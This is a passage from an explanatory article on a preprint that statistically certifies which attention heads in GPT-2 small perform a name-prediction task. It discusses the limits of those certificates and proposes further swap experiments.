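A certified set of heads does not fully explain how the model does the task. During a swap, the researchers change the heads only at the last position in the text, and the rest of the network keeps running. In GPT-2 small, the three heads can redirect the answer but can't produce it alone. They belong to a group that earlier researchers had named S-inhibition heads, which is part of a larger published circuit for the same task. Other heads in that circuit bring the right name to the output.

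The certificates also cover only the kinds of prompts tested. For the drink task, He and colleagues used 12 sentence templates with 149 names. A model might use other heads when the sentence has a different structure or the names appear much earlier in the text. The 5% limit on error applies to each certificate separately, so a long list of certified claims may contain a few false ones.

Even if a certificate identifies the right heads and covers a wide range of prompts, it doesn't establish which algorithm the model uses. Two models might each need two heads, but in one the heads might carry the name itself, and in the other only whether the first or second name was repeated. A swap could succeed in both models, because changing either piece of information can change the answer.

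Researchers could distinguish these possibilities with further swaps, using a second sentence with the same correct answer but the names in the opposite order. The swap should change the model's answer if the heads carry the name's position, but not if they carry the name itself. The statistical method of He and colleagues requires only a series of successes and failures, so it could certify how often a model follows either prediction. The claim about the algorithm would then have a known risk of error, though someone would first have to think of the right alternatives to test.

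A compiler proof covers only what its definition of observable behaviour includes, and these certificates similarly depend on which interventions and outcomes the researchers choose. Other groups have had little time to check the preprint's proofs or repeat its audits.
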